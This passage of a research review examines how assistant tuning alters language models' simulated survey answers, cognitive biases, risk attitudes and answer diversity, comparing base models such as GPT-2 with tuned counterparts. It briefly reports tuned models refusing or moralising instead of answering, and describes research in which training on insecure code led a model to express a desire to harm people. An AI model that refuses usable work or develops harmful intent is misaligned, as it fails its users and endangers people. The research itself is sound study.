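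Developers often want this change. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. They want a model to be able to identify it, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. An opinion researcher measuring how common the misconception is would need the model to assert it that often.

Tuning a model toward answers people approve of can change which answer it gives most often, which sharpening the base model's answers cannot do. This should bias the model toward the respectable answer on questions where people's conduct falls short of their standards, and cause little error where neither answer is more respectable. Comparing the model with survey answers may partly hide this bias, because human respondents also like to look good. Comparing it with records of behaviour, such as purchases or phone logs, would be a stricter test. The tuned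 model may also sometimes refuse or moralise instead of giving a usable answer.

### An assistant answering for someone else

Tuning may also change which character seems to be giving the answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

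This would explain why training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can lead it to express a desire to harm people, as though the code were evidence of a malicious author, and why this does not happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found an internal direction associated with the Assistant. The direction also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

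On this account, a tuned model that answers as a retired farmer is simulating an assistant imitating a farmer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call this second-order simulation and suggest that using the same assistant character to imitate every respondent makes the answers less varied. The account could also explain why tuned models are better at describing a distribution of answers than at producing one, since a helpful assistant would use what it knew to answer a factual question about the public.

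They acknowledge a simpler explanation, in which tuning lowers the entropy of the output, making it less varied, without involving any character. Their survey results fit both explanations. The base models shrank differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their human size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Either caricature or sharpening of the probabilities could cause that doubling. For example, if two groups split 60/40 and 40/60, raising the probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling gives 88/12 and 12/88, which widens the gap from 20 points to 77.

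The two explanations imply different results when both groups clearly lean the same way. The same sharpening turns splits of 60/40 and 80/20 into 88/12 and 99.9/0.1, which shrinks the gap between the groups from 20 points to 12. If tuned models doubled the gap on such questions, sharpening alone would be a poor explanation.

A second test of the entropy explanation is to raise the sampling temperature. If tuning had only raised the base model's probabilities to some power, a higher temperature would undo it, at least for one-word answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their tuned models at a temperature of 1.5, and the answers were still much less varied than the base models'. This is weak evidence against the entropy explanation, because the sharpening may have been too strong for a temperature of 1.5 to undo, and because temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas their models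 wrote whole replies.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to request, and had the model continue the user's text. In one version, heads led to a probability exercise and tails to planning the poisoning of a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the tuned model gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Sharpening an even split would not consistently favour the preferred task, so tuning must have done more than lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

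Tuning may have made text that leads toward harm less probable wherever it occurs, so this doesn't show that a character was responsible. But the model was writing the user's words, not the assistant's, so putting a survey prompt in a respondent's voice may not be enough to prevent tuning from affecting the answer. However, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the metadata of a computer notebook, much as a base model might. They are unsure how complete their account is.

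Examining the models' internals could settle more. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest finding the training stage at which answers lose their variety, and checking whether answers for different respondents pass through shared internal representations. Researchers could also suppress the representation of the Assistant while the model answers as various people. The persona account would gain strong support if the answers then varied as human answers do, but not if they became more varied without getting closer to those of the people simulated.

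### Cognitive biases

People's choices depart from strict logic in regular ways, so a good stand-in for them should often do the same. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned models on classic psychology experiments, including one on the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. A model might choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and then between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so a consistent chooser would pick the same amount both times. The bias score is the share choosing the $3,000 option when it is certain minus the share choosing it when it is not.

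They also tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These scores compare arguments about real things, where the believability of the conclusion matches the correct verdict, with arguments about invented words. All the scores run from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a bias in the same direction as people's. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a follow-up by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), added the open model OLMo-7B, shown in the last row of the table.

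| Base model → tuned model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci → text-davinci-002 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.55 |
| davinci → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
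| OLMo-7B → tuned OLMo-7B | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

In the 2023 experiments, the tuned models nearly always scored higher than the untuned ones. T5's increase in the certainty effect was not statistically significant, and the davinci models being compared differ in more than tuning. The Mistral pair better isolates the effect of instruction tuning, since its tuned version had no other kind of tuning.

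However, a base model can score near zero because it ignores the content of the question, even if it reasons poorly. In a third experiment, on how adding an inferior option sways a choice between products, davinci almost always chose whichever option came last. *Instructed to Bias* also scored base models by the probability of each listed answer, but tuned models by the text they wrote. It applied a correction only to the base models' scores, though a small check suggested that this made little difference.

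The strongest reason for caution comes from the base version of Mistral, whose certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated examples to show the format. The tuned version had reached about the same level without examples. The other base models stayed low even with examples. For Mistral at least, tuning may have revealed a tendency the model had already learned in pretraining, by helping it do the task.

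The 2025 follow-up tested this idea by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tuned each model separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three training runs per combination. They then scored the tuned models on 32 biases. The models grouped better by base model (0.104) than by instruction data (0.028) on a clustering measure where higher is better. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

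The paper concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining. The experiment supports this for differences between tuned models, although a score of 0.104 on a scale that goes up to 1 indicates only loose grouping. Tuning also changed the biases of OLMo-7B, whose score on invalid arguments went from 0.00 to 0.53 while its other two scores moved away from the human direction. Researchers should therefore expect tuning to change these biases, but they can't assume it will strengthen them. A higher score also isn't necessarily closer to people's, since a model can easily be more biased than the humans it replaces.

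### Attitudes to risk

Studies of risk have found both large effects of tuning and almost none. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. They used about 60 examples for each value, with a quarter held back for validation. They asked the model 180 times, with the options in random order, whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. Before this training, it mostly answered risk-neutral. After training on all three values, 98% of its answers were risk-averse.

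Narrowing alone can't explain this, because it would have pushed the answers further toward risk-neutral. The model also chose to put less money into a gamble with even odds of doubling the stake or losing it, and telling it to be risk-loving did not readily reverse the shift. When it read companies' earnings calls to predict their future investment, its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001.

The experiment is good evidence that training on ethics can alter a model's answers about money, but it doesn't show how much commercial tuning alters them. The training set was tiny. Unlike OpenAI's experiment with chosen values, this one had no control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, so some of the change may be a side effect of training on so few examples. The starting model also may not have been a true base model, since its name, mistral-ft-optimized-1227, suggests earlier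 fine-tuning.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its later stages of tuning and fitted its choices to prospect theory, a mathematical account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. For gambles with explicit odds, two of the main parameters barely changed. One was 0.88 after each stage (instruction tuning, preference tuning and the final reinforcement learning), and the other went from 0.80 to 0.81. Both fell steadily when the odds were implicit, but the theory fitted those choices poorly, and the paper reports no systematic effect of the later stages. It suggests that the initial supervised training may explain differences between the OLMo 3 models. The comparison begins after that training, so it can't show how the base model would have chosen.

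What a model is tuned on probably matters more than whether it has been tuned. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training on multiple-choice questions about financial and other risks could effectively adjust a model's risk preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training a model on a written description of its character changed its answers to risk questions far more than training it on demonstrations did. Researchers who use a tuned model to predict people's financial choices therefore can't assume that tuning has made the model cautious. The developer may also have changed the model's risk preferences through training that never mentioned money.

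## GPT-2 and other early base models as the untuned comparison

GPT-2 is an obvious candidate for the untuned comparison because OpenAI announced it in February 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and anyone can download it. It is weak by current standards, so a researcher can learn more from its successes than from its failures.

### What GPT-2 learned from

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Radford, Wu and colleagues gave the counts as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI later said that its original counts were wrong, so the three smaller models also appear in the literature as 124, 355 and 774 million. OpenAI released the smallest model first because it worried about misuse, and published the weights of the largest about nine months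 later.

The training text, called WebText, contains about eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues found that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, and filtering it by hand would have cost too much. They instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma (points from other users' votes). They left out links created after December 2017 and removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia.

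Human selection therefore still shaped GPT-2. OpenAI treated the votes as a rough sign that other people had found a link interesting, educational or funny, but used them only to choose which pages went into the training text. Nobody rated GPT-2's replies or wrote example answers for it to imitate. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the model as trained "simply to predict the next word", and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, likewise describes training on raw text without human labels. If GPT-2's answers lean toward the opinions that Reddit users like to share, assistant tuning can't be the reason.

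It helps that GPT-2's training text predates ChatGPT by almost five years, because newer base models may have learned from chatbots' writing. GPT-2 also cannot be repeating the published results of any survey conducted since 2018. But it has no information about later events, so it is useless for questions about, say, the Covid-19 pandemic.

GPT-2's weights are public, so a researcher can read the probability of every token, and others can rerun the same file years later. The file works as an untuned comparison only if it is not one of the versions that OpenAI tuned.

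### Comparing two continuations

GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, so it might follow a survey question with another survey question instead of an answer. Newer base models have similar problems. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, had base models continue a series of numbers because the models did not reliably follow chat templates or produce structured output.

To get GPT-2 to do a task, a researcher has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. For summaries, OpenAI ended the article with "TL;DR:", the label internet users put before a short version of a long post. Even with a good prompt, many outputs are unusable, including some stories in which fires burn under water. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

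Researchers therefore usually supply the possible answers and compare how probable each one is as a continuation. Radford and colleagues did this with the Children's Book Test, in which each sentence has a missing word and ten candidates to fill it. They computed the probability of each candidate together with the rest of the sentence, and took the candidate with the highest probability as the model's answer. The largest GPT-2 chose correctly for 93.3% of common nouns, compared with 96% for people. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the task is to identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. People score above 92% on that test.

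The log probability of a continuation $y$ with $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to score lower regardless of their meaning. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a character prefers tea or coffee, and gives the model the prompt "After dinner, Maria would rather have". The probabilities below are made up.

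| Continuation | Probability of each token | Total probability | Average log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.02 | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| a cup of coffee | 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.011 | −1.13 |

Tea has the higher total probability, but coffee has the higher average per token, largely because "of" is almost certain after "a cup" and raises the average. Neither result is much evidence of which drink Maria would prefer. It would be better to move the shared words into the prompt, so that it ends "would rather have a cup of", and compare the single words "tea" and "coffee". If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 43% for tea and 57% for coffee.

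Coffee might be ahead only because people write about cups of coffee more often. To check, the researcher can try a neutral prompt such as "On the table stood a cup of". If tea then gets 0.2 and coffee 0.5, the words about Maria raised the probability of tea by half and lowered that of coffee by a fifth. Dividing by the neutral probabilities would put tea ahead. But that correction also removes whatever the model has learned about how popular coffee is, which a researcher estimating the share of coffee drinkers would want to keep. Whether to correct depends on the research question, and researchers should decide before they see the results.

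There is some evidence that this kind of scoring works better than asking directly. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models could tell plausible events from implausible ones. Sentence probabilities did this well in both base and tuned models, though not as well as people. With most of the prompts that asked for a judgement, most models scored at or below chance. Instruction tuning sometimes made the probabilities less sensitive to plausibility, so scoring does not remove the effects of tuning. These results also concern plausibility rather than preference, and people do not necessarily want the events they find plausible.

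### When the likelier text is not the preferred one

Liu, Zhang and colleagues test the gap between plausibility and approval in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*. They trained GPT-2 further on each task's own texts, still only by predicting the next word, and then checked which of two replies had the lower loss, meaning the model gave it a higher probability. They report that GPT-2 could hardly pick the reply that people preferred, and give an example from each of three datasets.

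| Dataset and situation | Reply people preferred | Loss | Reply people rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories: a friend in a wheelchair needs help getting to the airport | Amy agrees to help | 0.023 | Amy stays at home to watch TV | 0.019 |
| Helpful, Honest and Harmless: a kitchen is on fire | Call the emergency services | 0.301 | Cover the flames with a metal lid | 0.254 |
| TruthfulQA: which London station to use for Hogwarts "in real life" | Hogwarts is fictional | 0.204 | King's Cross | 0.105 |

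The rejected reply had the lower loss in all three comparisons. Length is unlikely to explain all of them, because the two replies about Amy are about equally long and the rejected advice about the lid is longer than the preferred reply.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures measure how often a classifier approved of text that the model had written. Their own method, which rewards approved text, scored 93.5% on Moral Stories, compared with 55.8% for the further-trained GPT-2 medium. It scored 93.1% compared with 69.8% on a test of everyday duties, and 90.3% compared with 70.3% on avoiding toxic language. However, the classifiers that scored the text had also supplied the rewards, the same circularity that affects judge models. Human raters saw a much smaller difference. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the relevant value, average ratings rose from 4.77 to 5.25, from 4.57 to 4.91 and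 from 5.23 to 5.61, in the same order.

GPT-2's poor results are unsurprising given how it was trained. Half of the 20,000 examples in Moral Stories show immoral conduct, and the model learned to predict all of them, so nothing in its training favoured the moral half. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that most web text expresses either no moral judgement or one that people would reject. A larger model, GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, still scored 60.5% on Moral Stories and only 44.4% on duties when given four examples in its prompt.

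These results give anyone choosing a preference proxy reason not to assume that people approve of the more probable text. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 fails to predict what people say, since many people would answer "King's Cross" to the question about Hogwarts, and putting a lid on a burning pan is sensible.

Surveys of moral attitudes provide a more descriptive test. Studies such as *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) usually have the model complete a sentence of the form "People in [Country] believe [Topic] is [Moral judgment]" and compare the resulting scores with national survey results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two surveys that such studies use: the World Values Survey, which covers 55 countries and has a ten-point scale, and a 2013 Pew survey, which covers 39 countries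 and asks whether something is morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue.

*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) compared scores from three sizes of GPT-2 with the World Values Survey and Pew results. The correlations were negligible and occasionally negative. For every pair of moral words tried, the smallest model's scores correlated negatively with the Pew results, and the large model's scores correlated negatively with the World Values Survey. Among the other results, one combination of prompt and word pair reached a correlation of 0.14. Because the results depend so much on which words stand for "moral" and "immoral", the scores probably reflect the wording more than any knowledge of what people in different countries believe.

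No published study appears to have added GPT-2 specifically to rule out tuning as the source of another model's preferences. The closest is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-2 before and after tuning on summaries, which tested the training method. Researchers who want to use GPT-2 as a control must rely on studies that included it for other reasons.

### Reasoning tests from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models questions that tempt people into a particular mistake. Most came from the cognitive reflection test. In one question of this kind, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock in 264 days, and the task is to say when it covered half. The tempting answer is 132 days, but the correct one is 263. The remaining questions were semantic illusions, such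 as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though Noah built it.

The study used 150 reflection tasks and 50 illusions, and tested 455 people as well as the models. All the items were new, so that the models could not simply repeat known answers. Each answer counted as correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) or atypical (anything else). On the reflection tasks, people were correct 38% of the time and gave the intuitive answer 55% of the time. The early models up to GPT-3-babbage gave the intuitive answer less than 5% of the time, and most of their answers were atypical. For example, when asked when bats had half filled a cave, GPT-2 answered that the colony would take 60 days to double in size.

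text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. Then the pattern reversed. ChatGPT-3.5 was correct 59% of the time and intuitive 15% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 was correct 96% of the time and never intuitive.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), a preprint from the same project, used an earlier set of 200 tasks, so its figures differ slightly. It is more useful for studying tuning because it included base models from other developers.

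| Model | Tuned as an assistant? | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | No | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-2, largest | No | 2.5% | 14% | 83.5% |
| GPT-Neo | No | 16.5% | 20.5% | 63% |
| OPT 6.7B | No | 15.5% | 25.5% | 59% |
| BLOOM | No | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 6% | 63% | 31% |
| text-curie-001 | Yes | 11.5% | 33.5% | 55% |
| Open Assistant | Yes | 14% | 46.5% | 39.5% |
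| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 10.5% | 83% | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 79.5% | 8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Tuning does not explain, or at least not fully, why the rate of the human-like mistake rises from 14% in GPT-2 to 83% in text-davinci-003. BLOOM and LLaMA had not been tuned as assistants, yet both gave the mistaken intuitive answer more than half the time. GPT-2 rarely made the mistake because it usually failed to understand the question.

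Even GPT-2's score on the illusions, where it gave the tempting answer 40% of the time, is hard to interpret. A person who says that Moses took two of each animal usually knows that it was Noah. A model may not know this, so its wrong answer may not show an intuition overriding knowledge. To address this, the published study asked each model a follow-up question about the fact involved and counted the original answer as atypical if the model got the follow-up wrong.

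Weak models can also give correct answers by accident. GPT-3-babbage and GPT-3-curie each answered 15% of the reflection tasks correctly, but all except one of those correct answers came from a single type of question, which a model can get right by repeating the number that appears most often in the question.

Size, date and tuning all changed between GPT-1 and GPT-4, so we can't tell from the series which of them mattered. Comparing text-davinci-003 with ChatGPT-3.5 comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning text-davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably similar in size. But both are tuned models, and the training data for ChatGPT-3.5 may have included similar puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues also say that OpenAI began using reinforcement learning from human feedback with text-davinci-002, but OpenAI later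 said that it had trained that model by imitation.

ChatGPT's written-out reasoning explains only part of the change. When told to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 was correct about as often as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. The prompt mattered more for text-davinci-003, where adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" cut intuitive answers from 80% to 29%. A study using that prompt would have found a much smaller human-like bias in the same model.

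None of these tuned models was a good stand-in for the people in the study. On the reflection tasks, the total variation distance from the human answers works out at 0.33 for text-davinci-003, 0.40 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.58 for ChatGPT-4. Text-davinci-003 made the mistake too often, and the two ChatGPT models made it too rarely. GPT-2 would be further from the human answers than any of them, since people seldom gave atypical answers.

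### Reading times

Small and untuned models are better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure unexpectedness as *surprisal*, $-\log p$ of the word given the preceding text. A model predicts reading times well if its surprisal is high where readers slow down.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models often predicted reading times worse than base models. Even with special prompts, the tuned models did worse than smaller base models. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) cites evidence that the fit to reading times improves with model size up to a certain point, then worsens. It also found that training models to match reading times made them worse at predicting the next word.

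The reading studies don't show that GPT-2 is a good proxy for preferences, or which model will best predict a vote or a purchase. Pretraining minimises surprisal, so a base model has a natural advantage in predicting reading times. But people slow down at a word because they did not expect it, whether or not they like what it says. A voter can read a rival candidate's slogan quickly, for example, because it is familiar. The studies do show that a larger or more helpful model is not always more like people, which is a good reason to include a base model in a comparison.

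### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a tuned model answers that a household robot should ask before throwing away food, and a researcher wants to know whether tuning caused that answer. The researcher tests GPT-2 on the same question, using two continuations of equal length. There are four possible results.

| | The tuned model shows the judgement | The tuned model does not show it |
|---|---|---|
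| **GPT-2 shows it** | Assistant tuning is not needed for the judgement. | Tuning may have removed it, but so may greater size or newer training text. |
| **GPT-2 does not show it** | Tuning may have produced it, or GPT-2 may be too weak to show it. | Neither model provides evidence of the judgement. The prompt may be at fault, or a stronger base model may show it. |

The top-left result is the most informative, because one untuned model with the judgement is enough to show that a model can acquire it without tuning. But this result doesn't show where the tuned model got its answer. Raters could have taught it the same judgement independently, or strengthened a slight tendency into a near-certainty, so the researcher should compare the strength of the two preferences as well as their direction.

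Agreement can also be accidental, like the correct answers from GPT-3-babbage. GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to "should ask" than to "should throw" because "should ask" is a more common phrase. Changing the situation so that the sensible answer reverses would help detect this. A robot clearing away an empty wrapper doesn't need to ask, so if GPT-2 still favors "should ask" by the same margin, its output reflects the phrase rather than the situation.

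Researchers are most likely to misinterpret the bottom-left result. The reasoning tests produced it with GPT-2 and text-davinci-003, and the other base models showed that tuning was the wrong explanation. GPT-2's failure is more informative if it can handle easy questions in the same format, for example by preferring that the robot throw away rotten food rather than fresh food. If it fails those too, the comparison shows nothing about tuning, and the researcher needs a stronger base model.

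GPT-2 would almost certainly have failed if the *Preference Proxies* study had asked it to list seven sub-tasks for Overcooked, and that failure would have meant little. Even the tuned text-ada-001 matched none of them. A fairer test would compare the probability GPT-2 assigns to each listed sub-task with the probability it assigns to an implausible one of similar length, such as throwing the soup on the floor.

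### davinci-002 as a later alternative

OpenAI's davinci-002 (not the tuned text-davinci-002) is one candidate for a stronger base model. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic testing contaminated new steel. They regard it as the last model in its family trained without reinforcement learning, and believe its training data contains no text written by earlier language models.

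Researchers gave models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and had them continue. They then compared each continuation with what the human writer had written next, on six dimensions of style such as how narrative or how informal the text was. davinci-002 did very well for its age. It did especially well on how far a text relies on the reader's knowledge of the situation, a dimension on which most of the other models failed. Its style still shifted significantly from the human texts on three of the six dimensions. When the researchers repeated the test in Czech, it did not produce reliable text.

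The best model overall in English was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, even though Milička and colleagues could not rule out that it had learned from other models' output. Its style differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other. So the older models' cleaner training data did not make up for whatever advantages the newer model had, at least in imitating style. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar trend in behaviour in the Qwen family, where newer base models predicted people's responses in psychology experiments better than older ones.

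Neither study measured davinci-002's preferences, and a model that writes in a human style may not choose as people do. The main advantage of davinci-002 over GPT-2 is that its failures are harder to blame on an inability to follow the text. However, OpenAI has not released its weights, so a researcher depends on the company's service and can't be sure of repeating the study later, whereas GPT-2 will give the same probabilities for as long as someone keeps the file. Comparing davinci-002 with a current ChatGPT model would still be confounded by differences other than tuning.

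## Matched base models and training checkpoints

If davinci-002 and a current ChatGPT model answer differently, the cause could be their size, date or training text rather than tuning. Researchers can rule out these other explanations by putting the same questions to a *matched pair*, which is a base model and the tuned model made from it. For example, Meta publishes the base model Llama 3.1 8B and the Instruct model it tuned from that base. The two have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so neither can do better merely because it is larger or started from newer text.

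The two models still differ in everything the developer did after pretraining, which often includes instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Comparing only these two models cannot show which of those steps mattered. The tuning text may also contain facts the base model never encountered. The prompts usually differ as well, because a tuned model takes a message in a chat format, while a base model needs a passage to continue and often a few worked examples.

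### Drawing answers from a stated distribution

Jang and colleagues used matched pairs to test whether tuning damages a model's ability to produce varied answers. They told each model what distribution its answers should follow, asked for one answer, and repeated the prompt 200 times. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. One of these three was even, one put 80% of the weight on 1 and 5, and one put half the weight on a single number. Because the prompt stated the target, the test needed no human data. A model failed a target if the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of its answers was more than 0.20.

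| Family | Tuning | Average distance, base | Average distance, tuned | Targets failed, base → tuned (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Includes reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 → 4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Instruction tuning only, according to public descriptions | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Several stages, including preference tuning | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 → 5 |

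The tuned Qwen2.5 did as badly as a model that always gives the most common answer instead of matching the requested spread. Such a model would have distances of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50 on the five targets, an average of 0.54. Mistral's result suggests that instruction tuning alone can cause much of the damage.

The base models were also unreliable. All three failed both uneven five-number targets, with distances between 0.30 and 0.37, so tuning worsened an existing weakness. Tuning helped in one case, bringing Llama within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

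Jang and colleagues showed each base model three example questions with answers, so that it would not fail simply because it could not follow the instruction. The tuned models got the question in their chat format with no examples, so some of the gap could come from the difference in prompts.

### Stages, extra training and scaled weights

OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of tuning, so Jang and colleagues could test them all on the same targets. The average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Instruction tuning and preference tuning added similar amounts, and the final stage added about a third as much as either.

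Because each stage starts from the result of the previous one, the series does not show what preference tuning would do if applied directly to a base model. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run. The order stayed the same when Jang and colleagues repeated the draws with a different random seed, which rules out luck in the sampling but not in the training. A rise as small as the last one might not appear in a second training run.

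To check whether any long period of further training would have had the same effect, they tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developer made by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of non-instruction tokens. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540, so more training is not enough to cause the failure. The control is less informative about whether the failure depends on training with instructions in particular, because instruction tuning also uses a much smaller and more uniform set of texts than continued pretraining does. A model tuned on a small, uniform set of non-instruction texts would have been a closer match.

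Their last check dealt with the difference in prompts. A model's weights are its parameters. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the change that tuning made, and a researcher can add back any fraction of it:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning by a quarter. Jang and colleagues gave every version the same base-style prompt with three examples, so only the weights varied.

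| $\alpha$ | OLMo 2, base to instruction-tuned: average distance | OLMo 2: probability of the top answer | Qwen2.5, base to Instruct: average distance | Qwen2.5: probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
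| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The prompt made little difference for OLMo 2, whose instruction-tuned model scored 0.317 here and 0.321 in its chat format. It made more difference for Qwen2.5, which scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in the chat format. Changing only the weights still raised Qwen2.5's distance by 0.26, about three quarters of the gap in the original comparison.

These results are good evidence that the change in weights causes the narrowing, though they don't show which part of tuning produced that change. No developer trained the in-between versions, and mixing weights could have damaged the model. But a damaged model would probably spread its probability over more answers, and here the top answer became more probable as the error grew.

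### Describing what the model cannot sample

Tuning impaired only some ways of expressing a distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked the Llama pair for 20 draws in a single list, the average distance was about 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the tuned one. Writing a list is easier than answering 20 separate prompts because the model can balance each new entry against earlier ones.

GPT-4o showed a larger contrast, with an average distance of 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it stated the probabilities. In the second case, however, the prompt had already given the probabilities, so the model only had to repeat them.

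Survey questions are a better test, since the prompt does not contain the answer. On the 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's distance from the public was 0.46 when it answered as personas and 0.22 when it described the distribution of answers. The distance was still 0.48 when the personas were drawn from the people who had answered each question, so unrepresentative personas are unlikely to explain the gap. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to the public than the personas' answers, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. Three smaller tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families also did better when describing the distribution.

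However, all the models that answered the survey questions were tuned, and GPT-4o has no publicly available base model. Attributing the 0.46 to tuning therefore assumes that tuning affects opinions as it affected coins and numbers. That is plausible, but giving the same survey to a base model and its tuned version would test it directly. The published Pew results may also have been in the training data, which would help a model more when it describes the public's answers than when it answers as a persona.

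### Swapping base models and tuning data

Comparing a matched pair, a base model and its tuned version, shows what one tuning recipe did to one base model. To learn whether the recipe or the base model matters more, researchers can use a swap design, in which they tune two base models on each of two datasets and compare the four results.

Suppose two base models, A and B, are each tuned on the same two datasets. A's tuned versions choose the safe investment 70% and 66% of the time, and B's choose it 40% and 36% of the time. Changing the base model shifts the rate by 30 points, and changing the tuning data shifts it by 4. Tuning could still have a large effect, because these scores compare tuned models only with one another. Both datasets might have raised the rate by about 20 points, for example, and detecting that would require testing the untuned models as well.

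Itzhak and colleagues used this design in their 2025 study of cognitive biases, which found that tuned models resembled others with the same base more than others with the same instruction data. The two instruction datasets were quite different, since Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions with answers and Tulu-2 consists of conversations. Shuffling the labels at random gave a clustering score of 0.014, and grouping by instruction data was not significantly better. The tuning data had a detectable effect when the study used separate scores for 6,000 scenarios instead of one score per bias. Grouping by instruction data then scored significantly above chance (0.034), though still below grouping by base (0.066).

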